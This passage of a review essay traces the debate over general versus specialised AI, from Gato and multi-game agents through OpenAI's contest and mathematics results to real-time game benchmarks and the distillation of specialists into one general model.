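Ngo warned that the two approaches are ends of a spectrum, partly because people choose where one task stops and the next begins. For example, AlphaZero trained against itself and then played opponents with other styles. Playing these two kinds of opponents could count as one task, or as two tasks with some generalisation between them. Either way, the two cases are very similar, and Ngo was interested in generalisation between much less similar tasks.

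Ngo's emphasis on generalisation looks right in hindsight, since the leading systems of 2026 are descendants of the language models he pointed to. However, their success in mathematics came from both generalisation and direct training. Developers pretrain the models on broad text, then train them on large numbers of problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The prediction about chief executives is harder to check, even for a model that gives excellent business advice. Its training text includes many company histories, memos and management books, so it is hard to tell how much it is generalising and how much it is using what it read about the job.

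### Aguirre: autonomy, generality and intelligence together

By 2025, general models were in wide use, and the question was what else would make them dangerous. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. He argues that the greatest danger comes from systems high in all three, a combination only people had at the time, and he wants governments to prevent companies from building such systems.

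Generality matters in this account because it makes a system's scope hard to predict. A strong chess program makes moves that no person could foresee, but it only plays chess. People can be less sure what kinds of things a general model will do, because training it to predict text about everything can give it abilities its developers neither intended nor expected. Greater intelligence makes those abilities more effective, and autonomy lets the system use them before anyone has checked them.

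*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, applies the three properties to existing systems. AlphaGo is capable, but narrow and easy to control. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, and a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor capable. Aguirre considers these systems among the least problematic. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and need careful management. Like Drexler, he would build systems with broad abilities from limited parts and have people oversee how the parts work together.

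Aguirre's argument depends on generality in a single model, or in a composite system that acts as a single model. Aguirre doesn't treat a general training method as dangerous on its own, nor every general model as dangerous. This improves on arguing about generality alone, because the same model can be fairly safe when it answers questions and much less safe when it runs unsupervised with access to a company's computers.

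He wrote in March 2025 that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, and he explained why with a short calculation. If a job has 20 steps and each must be right, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes the whole job correctly with probability

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

A model could therefore know a great deal and still be a poor agent. He expected companies to work hard on this, and thought known techniques would probably be enough to bring AI planning to human level. That forecast has held up well. By late 2026, agents often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the gap in autonomy that still offered some protection in early 2025 has shrunk a lot.

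Aguirre's classification is less careful than his argument. He defines narrow AI as AI that "requires retraining for new tasks". His table of examples lists chess programs and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as narrow, but lists MuZero as general-purpose AI, next to GPT-4 and Claude. A MuZero network trained on chess needs retraining before it can play Go, so it is narrow by Aguirre's definition.

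Confusing the two meanings of generality would matter in a law. Aguirre wants developers to face strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties, with exemptions for more limited systems. Lawmakers would have to decide whether an exemption depends on the trained network or on the method used to train it. If it depends only on the network, a company could qualify by selling only specialized systems, while keeping a method and enough computing power to train something much broader. If it depends on the method, even a network that only plays chess might not qualify.

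## 2022 to 2026: one agent for many games and robots

GPT-3 could switch between tasks because every task was given to it as text. In 2022, DeepMind applied the same approach to screen images, button presses and robot joint movements with a model called Gato. Reed and colleagues converted the observations and actions from Gato's 604 tasks into one sequence of tokens and trained the network to predict the next token, as a language model does. Two members of the team, Emilio Parisotto and Sergio Gómez Colmenarejo, had worked on the distilled Atari networks of 2015.

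### One sequence for words, pictures and movements

The developers needed a rule for converting each kind of data:

- Text becomes word fragments, each with a number from 0 to 31,999.
- An image becomes a row of squares, each 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. A small network turns each square into a list of numbers that the main network can process.
- A button press becomes a whole number from 0 to 1,023.
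- A continuous quantity, such as the torque on a joint, goes onto a scale from −1 to 1. The scale has 1,024 equal bins, and the token is the bin number plus 32,000.

A torque of 0.3, for example, lies 65% of the way from −1 to 1. Since 0.65 × 1,024 = 665.6, it falls in bin 665 and becomes token 32,665. A button press can have the same token number as a word fragment, so Gato has to distinguish them by context.

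Each moment of a game or a robot's movement becomes a run of observation tokens, a separator and then the action tokens. Training reduces

loss = −Σ m(l) · log p(token l | all earlier tokens)

where m(l) is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Gato therefore learns to predict words and actions, but not the next image. If it gives the recorded button press a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.11.

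Two tasks in the same simulator can look identical, so the developers normally began each test by giving Gato part of a recording of a successful attempt at the task. Gato then received an observation, produced the action tokens one at a time and got the next observation.

Gato didn't learn any of this by trial and error. For the simulated tasks, Reed and colleagues recorded other agents, most of them specialists, as those agents learned by trial and error, and kept the episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's return. This is close to the distillation of 2015, except that Gato learned from recorded actions instead of the teachers' probabilities. Text and images made up only 15% of the training sequences. The network had 1.2 billion weights, fewer than GPT-2, because it had to run fast enough to control a real robot arm.

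### Gato's results

For the simulated tasks, Reed and colleagues adapted the human-normalised score by putting the specialist that supplied the recordings at 100%, in place of a human. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks. The results varied a good deal by domain:

| Domain | Gato | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 51 games | Average human score or better in 23 | 44 for a network of the same size trained only on Atari |
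| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world), hardest level | 75% | 77% and 90% for two systems trained on that level alone |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm), 45 tasks | Above 50% of the expert's score on 44, above 90% on 3 | Expert = 100% |
| DM Control Suite (simulated bodies), 30 tasks | Above 50% of the expert's score on 21 | Expert = 100% |
| Stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes with a real arm | 50.2% success | 49% for a network trained only on stacking |

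The gap in the Atari row could reflect interference between tasks sharing the network, less practice on Atari, or both. Only about a fifth of Gato's training sequences came from Atari. In conversation, Gato's replies were usually relevant but often superficial or wrong.

The team kept four tasks out of training to test Gato on new ones. They couldn't teach it a new task with examples in the prompt, as GPT-3's users do, because its context window held only 1,024 tokens. Two full-resolution images from the robot's cameras would fill 128 tokens, so the window would hold less than half a second of movement. That is enough to identify a familiar task but too short to teach Gato a new one.

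They instead fine-tuned a smaller version of the network, with 364 million weights, on demonstrations. They compared no pretraining with pretraining on all the data, on data from the new task's domain, and on text and images only.

| Held-out task | Best starting point | Effect of pretraining on text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright | Everything | None |
| Assembly with a simulated arm | Everything, slightly ahead of the same domain | Harmful |
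| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Same domain, with no visible gain from adding the rest | Helpful |
| Boxing (Atari) | No pretraining | Harmful |

Data from outside the domain helped on two of the four tasks. Reed and colleagues suggest that Boxing looks too different from the other data, which is a little surprising because that data included dozens of Atari games.

### Forty-one Atari games

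Google researchers trained another generalist agent at about the same time, using only Atari games. *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Xu and Lee, 2022) describes how one network learned 41 games from about a billion recorded experiences of both good and bad play.

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer learns by imitation, but it can learn from bad play without copying it because it predicts the return as well as the action. It learns which actions go with a low final score and which go with a high one. When it plays, it first estimates how likely each return is from the current position, then gives more weight to the higher ones.

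Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to returns of 0, 50 and 100 points. Multiplying these by weights of 1, 5 and 25 and rescaling them gives 13%, 33% and 54%. The agent now usually picks the return of 100 and then chooses an action that fits it. Earlier versions needed a person to enter a sensible target score for each game.

The network's interquartile mean score across the 41 games was roughly at human level. It scored almost twice as high as single networks trained on all the games by other methods, and its performance was comparable to that of 41 specialist networks, each trained on one game. It also did better when trained on the full range of play than on expert play alone, whereas Gato's developers had filtered their data to favor expert play.

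Xu and Lee also report fine-tuning it on five other Atari games with a small amount of recorded play. It consistently scored higher than networks pretrained in other popular ways. This is more encouraging than Gato's result in Boxing. But the other networks had also seen a lot of Atari, so the result is better evidence about the training method than about the value of learning 41 games.

### The specialists came first

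One criticism of Gato is that someone first had to build an agent that could do each simulated task before Gato could copy it, and Gato usually did the task worse. The distilled Atari networks had already shown on a smaller scale that one network can store many skills. On this view, the Gato project showed that a network can also store them in a common format, but not that the skills help each other.

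Gato's most impressive transfer result is open to the same objection. All the stacking data in its pretraining showed a red block being stacked on a blue one. Reed and colleagues collected 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green and fine-tuned Gato on them. It then succeeded in 60% of attempts on the real robot arm. A network trained from scratch on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

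That is a huge gain, but it's hardly surprising that a network with practice at stacking red on blue beats one with no practice at all. Anyone who owned the specialists would start from the nearest one, which here is a network that only stacks red on blue. The fair measure is:

benefit of breadth = score of the fine-tuned generalist − score of the fine-tuned nearest specialist

with the same new data for both. Reed and colleagues didn't run that comparison. The closest they came was pretraining on a single domain, which did as well as pretraining on everything in the apple task and almost as well in assembly. They also trained a small network, with 79 million weights, on Meta-World alone. It succeeded 96.6% of the time across 50 tasks.

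The reply is that Gato was too small. Reed and colleagues expected larger networks trained on broader data to learn new tasks from little data, and argued that general methods have tended to overtake specialised ones as computing power grows. They compared networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights. The larger ones did clearly better after the same amount of training, and needed fewer demonstrations to adapt to stacking new shapes.

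The curve for familiar tasks only weakly supports this reply, because a bigger network may simply have room to store more skills. The stacking result is better evidence. If the argument is right, it should become possible to train generalists without specialist teachers, and training on many tasks should help with new ones. Later projects have tested both predictions.

### Sharing data between robots

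Robotics is a good test of whether training on broad data helps, because each laboratory has little data of its own. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions. It then trained shared networks on part of the data and compared them with networks that individual laboratories had developed for their own robots.

The smaller shared network, RT-1-X, succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratories' own methods on robots with little data. On robots with plenty of data, it did worse than networks trained on each robot alone, and only the much larger RT-2-X made up the difference. These results fit the reply about scale rather well. They also answer part of the objection, since the comparison is with a specialist for the same robot rather than an untrained network.

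Pretraining on games may also help robots. *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (2026) compares two starting points for policies on LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles household objects. Policies that started from game pretraining succeeded in 1,811 of 2,000 attempts (90.55%), compared with 1,718 (85.90%) for the others. Of the 93 extra successes, 80 came from two groups of tasks, one that varies the positions of objects and one that varies the objects themselves. In the group that varies the goal, the difference was a single attempt. Each total combines the results of four policies, each fine-tuned separately for one group, so it measures transfer to specialists rather than the performance of one general policy.

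### Commercial games

By the mid-2020s, researchers had moved from short, simple Atari games to current commercial games. DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, follows a user's instructions in many three-dimensional games. DeepMind built it on its Gemini language model and reported that it roughly doubled the task success rate of the first SIMA. It also did better than the first SIMA in two games that DeepMind had kept out of training, MineDojo (a research version of Minecraft) and ASKA. But SIMA 2 had a much stronger language model than its predecessor, so the improvement can't all be due to playing more games.

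NitroGen separates these causes better, because it uses no language at all. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, wanted far more data than laboratories could afford to record, and noticed that some players post videos with a picture of their gamepad in the corner, which lights up as they press the buttons. The team turned these videos into training data as follows:

1. They collected 71,000 hours of video and located the gamepad by matching it against about 300 pictures of controllers.
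2. A network read the buttons and joysticks from each pair of frames. On recordings where the true inputs were known, it got 96% of the button readings right.
3. They discarded stretches in which the player did little, because a model trained on everything too often did nothing. About 40,000 hours remained, from more than 1,000 games.
4. They covered up the gamepad in the videos so that the model couldn't read the answer off the screen.

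The model takes a single frame as input and outputs the next 16 actions. It has no memory and can't plan. Even so, one set of weights completed a fair share of 30 tasks in ten games without fine-tuning, though the tests paused the game while the model computed. It did about as well in games with randomly generated levels as in games with fixed ones, so it can't have relied only on memorised routes.

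This meets the first forecast. NitroGen learned from ordinary players, and nobody had to train a thousand specialists first.

For the second forecast, Magne and colleagues left one game out of pretraining, fine-tuned the model on it, and compared the result with a network of the same design trained from scratch on the same data with the same computing budget. They did this for two games. In a roguelike (a game of randomly generated levels) seen from above at an angle, pretraining raised the task-completion rate by an average of 10%. In a three-dimensional action role-playing game, the average was 25%. With 30 hours of data from the role-playing game, the gains by type of task were:

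| Type of task | Relative gain from pretraining |
|---|---|
| Combat | 52% |
| Navigation | 25% |
| Tasks peculiar to the game | 5% |

These gains are relative, so a rise of 52% could mean going from 25% of tasks to 38%. Action role-playing games made up over a third of the training hours, more than any other genre, which probably explains why the gain was larger in that game. The comparison is again with a network trained from scratch, and a network first trained on one similar role-playing game might have gained nearly as much in combat.

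The Lumine agents give some reason to think that a specialist trained on one game can do well on similar games. The first agent started from a pretrained vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) and learned to play Genshin Impact, an open-world fantasy game. *Lumine* (2025) reports that, with no fine-tuning, the agent then completed the opening chapter of Honkai: Star Rail in five hours and a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves. Its game training covered only Genshin Impact, so training on many games clearly isn't necessary for this kind of transfer. Both new games resemble Genshin Impact in style and controls, and all three come from Chinese studios that make similar games.

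Other projects trained agents on more games. ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent trained on over 500 billion tokens, including recorded play and general multimodal data. The agent doubled the best earlier success rate in Minecraft and came close to human performance in web games it hadn't trained on.

Lumine 2, released in December 2026, trained on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. Zou (2026) describes it in *Lumine 2* as the first agent to finish the main storylines of modern big-budget games. It completed Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23. It sees only the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. It takes in five screenshots a second and runs on the same gaming graphics card as the game, according to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). It keeps the last 24 seconds of play in memory, along with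 its own reasoning from several minutes back.

Lumine 2 also finished the story of Phantom Liberty, an expansion of Cyberpunk 2077 that was absent from its training. Playing successfully for so many hours is impressive, but the expansion keeps the controls, combat and most of the rules of the original, so it is closer to a new map than to a new game. Games absent from training are a harder test, and Faisal counts 14 of them among the 35 in the evaluation. The agent made hours of progress in each, but the developers published no success rates or retry counts for individual games, so it isn't clear how reliable that progress is.

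This is a large change from Gato, which didn't learn Boxing any faster after training on dozens of other Atari games. The supporters of scale were right that agents of this kind would improve and start to cope with unfamiliar games. It's less clear that training on many games caused the improvement. Lumine 2 started from a language model with 9 billion weights, whose training text probably covered many of these games, and completion times don't show how much of the agent's skill came from that text and how much from playing 134 games.

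### Controls carry over better than worlds

To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers have to vary it while holding other things constant. Luo and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that varied the amount of data, the number of different game worlds and the size of the model across 120 configurations of continued pretraining. More data improved performance in the training worlds. Adding worlds improved performance in related new worlds but helped little in very different ones.

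The benefits also changed during training. Early on, the model seemed to be learning the interface: what the keys do, how far the view turns when the mouse moves, and how long to hold a button. This helped in nearly every world. Later the model was learning about particular worlds, which helped only in those worlds and similar ones.

That explains much of the earlier evidence. NitroGen's pretraining helped most with fighting and walking around, which work in similar ways across many games, and least with mechanics specific to one game.

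*Game2Player* (2026) found something similar when it compared training data from two sources: a vision-language model that played from screenshots while the game was paused, and computer programs that played with precisely timed key presses. On PlayerBench, a test that also pauses the game, 190,000 examples from the vision-language model raised a small model's progress from 12.7% to 25.1%, while 1.37 million from the programs raised it only to 17.3%. On GameWorld, which uses games from outside the training collection, training on the programs' play alone gave the best results, probably because the timing of key presses carries over to new games.

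A shared interface makes transfer possible, but it can also make transfer look broader than it is. Luo and colleagues point out that object recognition may transfer across a change of appearance more easily than control skills transfer from buttons to a mouse. An instruction such as "gather wood" means the same in many games, but the agent still has to learn what wood looks like in each game and which key collects it. If the tests all use a keyboard and mouse, an agent gets credit for controls it already knows, and evaluators can easily miss a failure to learn the rules.

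Training in the game itself still helps a lot. Gamer, an agent that builds on the study by Zhang and colleagues, first trained on about 2,400 hours of recorded play from several games. It then reached 34.4% and 47.9% of the milestones on two side quests in Honkai: Star Rail that Gamer's developers had held out of training. After further training in that game, including trial and error with automatically checked rewards, it reached 80.0% and 83.6%. The quests were still new to the agent but the game was familiar, so the second pair of scores shows how much familiarity with a game helps, not how well the agent would do in a new one.

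Training on surprisingly few games can be enough for some transfer to new ones. Luo and colleagues also describe work by Yi and colleagues (2026), who distilled simple rule-based players of two or three browser games into one model with 4 billion weights. In two other browser games, the model completed the opening task in 26 and 24 of 30 attempts, while the best alternatives completed it in at most 19 and 12. On a longer task, the model kept its lead in only one of the games. It got 39.4% of the way in Doodle Jump, against 24.3% for the best alternative, but 58.0% in GeoDash, against 59.6%.

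### Learning the rules of a new game

According to Zou, controls are no longer the main obstacle for Lumine 2. Its recurring failures are in memory and in learning during play. These failures raise the question of how fast a network can learn an unfamiliar game's rules, and whether having learned earlier games speeds this up.

Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, measured this in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Their network, WARC, predicts the next frame from recent frames and actions, but doesn't choose moves. The team pretrained it on recordings of people playing some of the games and tested it on others. After each prediction during a test, WARC receives the actual frame and takes 20 small training steps on the data received so far, which researchers call test-time training.

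Onoda and colleagues went through the code of 20 games, identified 69 recurring rules, such as "this tile rotates whatever is on it", and scored only the cells that each rule changes. Overall accuracy would be useless here because most of the screen stays the same from one move to the next, so a program that copies the last frame gets 98.8% of the cells right. They counted a rule as learned once the network's average accuracy, over all the times the rule had applied so far, reached 70% and stayed there.

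Suppose the network's accuracy on successive occasions is 20%, 60%, 90%, 100% and 100%. Its average is 67.5% after four occasions, just below the required 70%. After five it is 74%, and the network passes if the average stays at or above 70%. Networks that learn faster score higher because early mistakes stay in the average.

WARC learned half the rules within 36 exposures and 62% within 100, more than twice the share of any rival. With its weights frozen, it learned few rules. DreamerV3 trained on the new games in the same way and did poorly, so training during the test wasn't enough by itself. WARC could also predict the results of moves it hadn't seen, such as a familiar key pressed in a new place, so it hadn't just memorised the recording. Its predictions were somewhat worse on the next level, and much worse there for mouse clicks. Onoda and colleagues also combined WARC with a simple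 program that explores the game. This tripled the program's score for efficient play, and most of the gain came from the training during the test.

Wider pretraining helped on new games, but only after test-time training. While their weights stayed fixed, the networks with wider pretraining had no advantage. The experiment used five held-out games and one random seed, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, a test of the frozen network would miss the benefit, because the earlier games made the network better at learning a new game without making it better at playing one straight away.

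The adapted networks are also specialists again, each fitted to one game. WARC starts each recording from the same general pretrained weights, updates them during the recording, and discards the updated weights at the end.

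## 2024 to 2026: general language models overtake specialists and are partly built from them

A specialist fine-tuned from a general model usually beats that model at the specialist's task, but it may not beat the next general model. OpenAI found this in programming contests, stopped training specialists for them, and later won medals with general models.

### Contest programming: o1-ioi and o3

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three OpenAI systems. The first, o1, is a general language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming problems to make o1-ioi, which it entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The third, o3, is o1's general successor.

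The IOI allows 50 submissions per problem and gives points for subtasks, so the developers also designed a procedure around o1-ioi:

1. They split each problem into its subtasks, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each one.
2. The model wrote random test inputs, and the procedure grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of them.
3. It ranked the groups by a learned estimate of quality and by how many tests their programs failed. The developers had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.
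4. It submitted up to 50 of the best programs, starting with the hardest subtask.

The developers also measured each part of this on Codeforces, a website that rates people on their results in programming contests:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2,214 |
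| o3 | 2,724 |

Only 134 of the 541 points that separate o1-ioi from o1 came from the extra training. The hand-designed procedure added the rest, and more than half of the total came from one simple rule about public tests. o3 then gained another 510 points without the procedure. Under the standard Elo formula for ratings, a player who is 510 points ahead should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−510/400)) ≈ 0.95

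At the olympiad itself, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, about the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems with the normal limit, and it scored 396. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI used a crude selection rule, submitting the 50 that had taken the most computing to generate.

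o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. When it couldn't easily tell whether a program was right, it often wrote a second one that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the answers. Nobody had programmed this step, whereas the developers of o1-ioi had designed their tests by hand.

The comparison was uneven because o3 had much more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version that attempted the olympiad problems also had newer training data. A specialist made from o3 might well have beaten o3. Still, the result shows that a round of specialisation helped less than a round of general progress, which is discouraging for a company that would have to repeat the specialisation for every new model.

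The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* reports that OpenAI trained no special model for the 2025 IOI. The company entered a group of general reasoning models, which finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants.

### Olympiad mathematics

Mathematics followed the same pattern. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm and searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 solved only geometry problems. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, people first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems needed up to three days to solve some of them. Human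 contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, a general-purpose reasoning model scored 35 of 42, enough for gold, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that the model kept to the human time limits, used no tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and that former medallists graded them. Google's Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning version of its general model, also scored 35. The problems change every year, so the scores of 28 and 35 aren't strictly comparable, but the later models clearly needed less help.

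The contest was also partly a comparison between general training methods and general models. AlphaProof extended AlphaZero's training method from board games to formal proofs, though it needed new training to do so. The 2025 models show how much mathematics a network can learn while also being able to do other things.

Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes, wrote of the company's model that "this isn't an IMO-specific model" and credited new general techniques for tasks whose answers are hard to check. But its developers did have the olympiad in mind. Alexander Wei, who led the work, told Scientific American that the model came from a mathematics team called MathGen, which made "a mad dash" for the contest in the last few months. Google DeepMind also prepared Gemini for the contest, giving it a collection of good solutions to learn from and general hints about olympiad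 problems.

A model can therefore be general in what it does even if its developers prepared it for one contest. The best evidence that OpenAI's model was general came a few weeks later, when the company used it, unmodified, as the strongest model in its IOI group. This evidence would be stronger if the second contest had been in a field further from mathematics than programming.

### New theorems and new proteins

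By 2026 OpenAI was applying its models to open problems, for which there is no olympiad-style preparation. *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) reports that in August the company credited an internal version of Astra, then its next major model, with ten results in geometry, cryptography, quantum computing and pure mathematics. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra as a general product, so those results came from a general model in the ordinary sense.

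The larger release of October 6 is harder to classify. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave the model. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and proved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes all this to an "internal frontier model" that the company hopes to release. The announcement doesn't report how much mathematical training the model had or how well it does anything else. It does report that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues point out that this rules out the huge teams of agents OpenAI had used before, so most of the results probably didn't need an elaborate system around the model. But the most famous result,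 a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, came from a different procedure and probably took far more computing.

The subjects covered most broad areas of mathematics, but they all belonged to one field, so a mathematical specialist could have produced the same list.

*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes the GPT-6 models as general-purpose and shows them designing proteins using reasoning and code, a task biologists usually give to specialised models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets. The general model did the designing, but specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the result came from both kinds of model.

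### Games that don't wait

Specialists still outperform general models when there is no time to think. Luo and colleagues describe a test of Gamer, the game agent from the previous section, on four public game benchmarks. When the games paused for each decision, OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52.1 points, and a Gamer policy with 8 billion weights averaged 33.9. When the games kept running, GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 17.6 and Gamer's policy only to 29.5. Gamer plays several games, so it is a specialist only in comparison with models that also do other tasks, such as writing.

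Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, explain how a good decision turns into a bad one. They distinguish a model's response time from the age of its action:

response time = time of answer − time of observation

action age = time the action takes effect − time of observation

In a real-time game, a move has to be safe when it takes effect. In one round of Snake, turning left was safe when the model looked at the board, but the model took 824 milliseconds to answer and the game advances every 667. The snake had already moved down by the time it turned, and it ran into an obstacle.

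The RealtimeBench benchmark has six types of simple game and scores progress from 0 to 100. GPT-6.1 Sol beat Jev, a much faster model that picks from a list of options, in five of the six when the games paused for each answer. When the games kept running, Sol averaged 1.5 and Jev averaged 13.5. Sol took about 19 seconds to answer, compared with half a second for Jev. Jev specializes in making quick choices rather than in games, and its score was also poor, as no model in the comparison averaged more than 16.6.

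Speed also matters in big commercial games. *ZETA* (2026) describes a game-trained agent that completed 66% of 47 mission segments in Grand Theft Auto V. GPT-6.2 Sol, controlling the game directly from the screen, completed 36% under the same conditions and 74% when the game paused while the model reasoned. The game-trained agent runs on a server with eight high-end processors and relies on Kimi-K3, a general language model, for high-level planning.

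In all these cases the general model seems able to choose the right actions but too slow to take them in time. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) supports this more directly. Pausing its real-time tasks, with nothing else changed, raised the pass rate of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, from 6.0% to 29.8%. Luna still failed most of the tasks, so speed wasn't its only problem.

The faster system doesn't always win, either. On *Realtime-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 18% of attempts when it reasoned briefly and 11% when it reasoned for longer. Jev succeeded in 12%, and OpenAI's own fast decision model in 9%.

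One way around the problem is to have a slow model write instructions for a fast one. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol analyze Jev's failures between games, test corrections in paused copies of the games, and write instructions, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again in Mario. They kept new instructions only if Jev scored higher with them on a separate set of tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average score on the test tasks had risen from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six types of game and no change to its weights.

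A general model can also write the fast game-playing program itself. In *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol plays a space-combat game in which its ship is usually destroyed before its next action arrives. AutoPILOT lets the model write a small controller program, hand the game over to it, and return when something needs the model's attention. Within the first 90 seconds, the model lost three times, then its controller took over and won.

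### An argument against aiming for generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, think specialists should win in general, not just when time is short. They start from the claim that people aren't general, because people are good at what their ancestors needed to survive and bad at most other things. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with an ordinary chess program.

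Goldfeder and colleagues therefore want researchers to drop AGI as a goal and pursue superhuman adaptable intelligence instead. Such a system can learn to exceed people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do at all. They measure it by how fast it acquires a new skill, not by how many skills it has. This is close to Chollet's measure, but they reject his use of human intelligence as the benchmark.

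They give three arguments against generality. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem, so an algorithm does well when it suits the problems it is given. Computing power and energy are finite, so spreading them over more tasks leaves less for each. Tasks that share weights can also interfere with each other. They expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to be worse at predicting protein structures than a specialist like AlphaFold.

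The theorem is weak support for this because it covers all possible problems, most of which have no learnable pattern. The tasks people care about have a lot in common, so practice at one can help with another and the budget isn't simply divided between them. The theorem rules out a learner that is best at every possible problem, but it doesn't show whether one network can do both a company's accounting and its programming.

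Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind similarly objected that LeCun's side was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis considers brains general because they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both points seem right, but the reply doesn't help much in choosing between a specialist and a generalist.

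The argument from limited resources is better. By this argument, a specialist should win when both systems have the same computing budget and the tasks have little in common. The contest results don't refute that, because o3 had a larger budget than o1-ioi. They show that companies have been willing to spend so much more on general models that the specialists' advantage per unit of computing often hasn't mattered.

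The proposed goal also needs more generality than the title suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues expect fast adaptation to depend on generic knowledge, which a network can learn from large amounts of unlabelled data. Such a system would first learn broad weights and then specialise, much as BERT did. The researchers want the final system to be a specialist but object less to starting with a generalist.

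### Specialists as teachers

Developers now build general models with specialist skills by training specialists and then combining them. The idea goes back to the distilled Atari networks of 2015, but the specialists now start from the same pretrained model.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, used it to train an agent that operates computer programs with a mouse and keyboard. They started from UI-TARS, an existing agent of this kind, and chose five professional applications:

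1. For each application, they trained a copy of the agent by reinforcement learning. One model invented practice tasks and made them harder as the agent improved. Another watched each attempt and judged which steps had helped.
2. They collected successful attempts by the five specialists and trained a single new agent to imitate them.
3. They gave that agent further reinforcement learning on all five applications.

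The reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same step with each other, a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation):

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward of the group) / spread of the group's rewards

If four attempts receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. Rewards of 100, 100, 0 and 0 would give the same advantages. As with PopArt, a task can't dominate training just because its rewards are larger.

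| Training | Success rate over the five applications |
|---|---|
| None (UI-TARS) | 11.3% |
| One agent trained on all five from the start | 30.6% |
| Five specialists, each on its own application | 32.2% |
| One agent distilled from the specialists, then trained on all five | 34.5% |

The second and third rows fit the usual account of interference. The last row is more surprising, because one set of weights beat five specialists on their own applications. Part of that gain may come from the third step, since the specialists didn't get an equivalent round of training. The comparison between 30.6% and 34.5% has the same weakness. Still, a developer who wants one good agent and has the extra computing power has a reason to train the specialists first.

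DeepSeek does this at the scale of a leading language model. Its report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) describes specialists in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. DeepSeek trained each specialist from the same base checkpoint with its own large run of reinforcement learning, then used the specialists to generate training data for the final model. Trained on this data, the final model was only slightly worse than each specialist in its own domain, and more reinforcement learning closed most of the gap. In that last stage, DeepSeek mixed the domains instead of training on them one after another, to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned.

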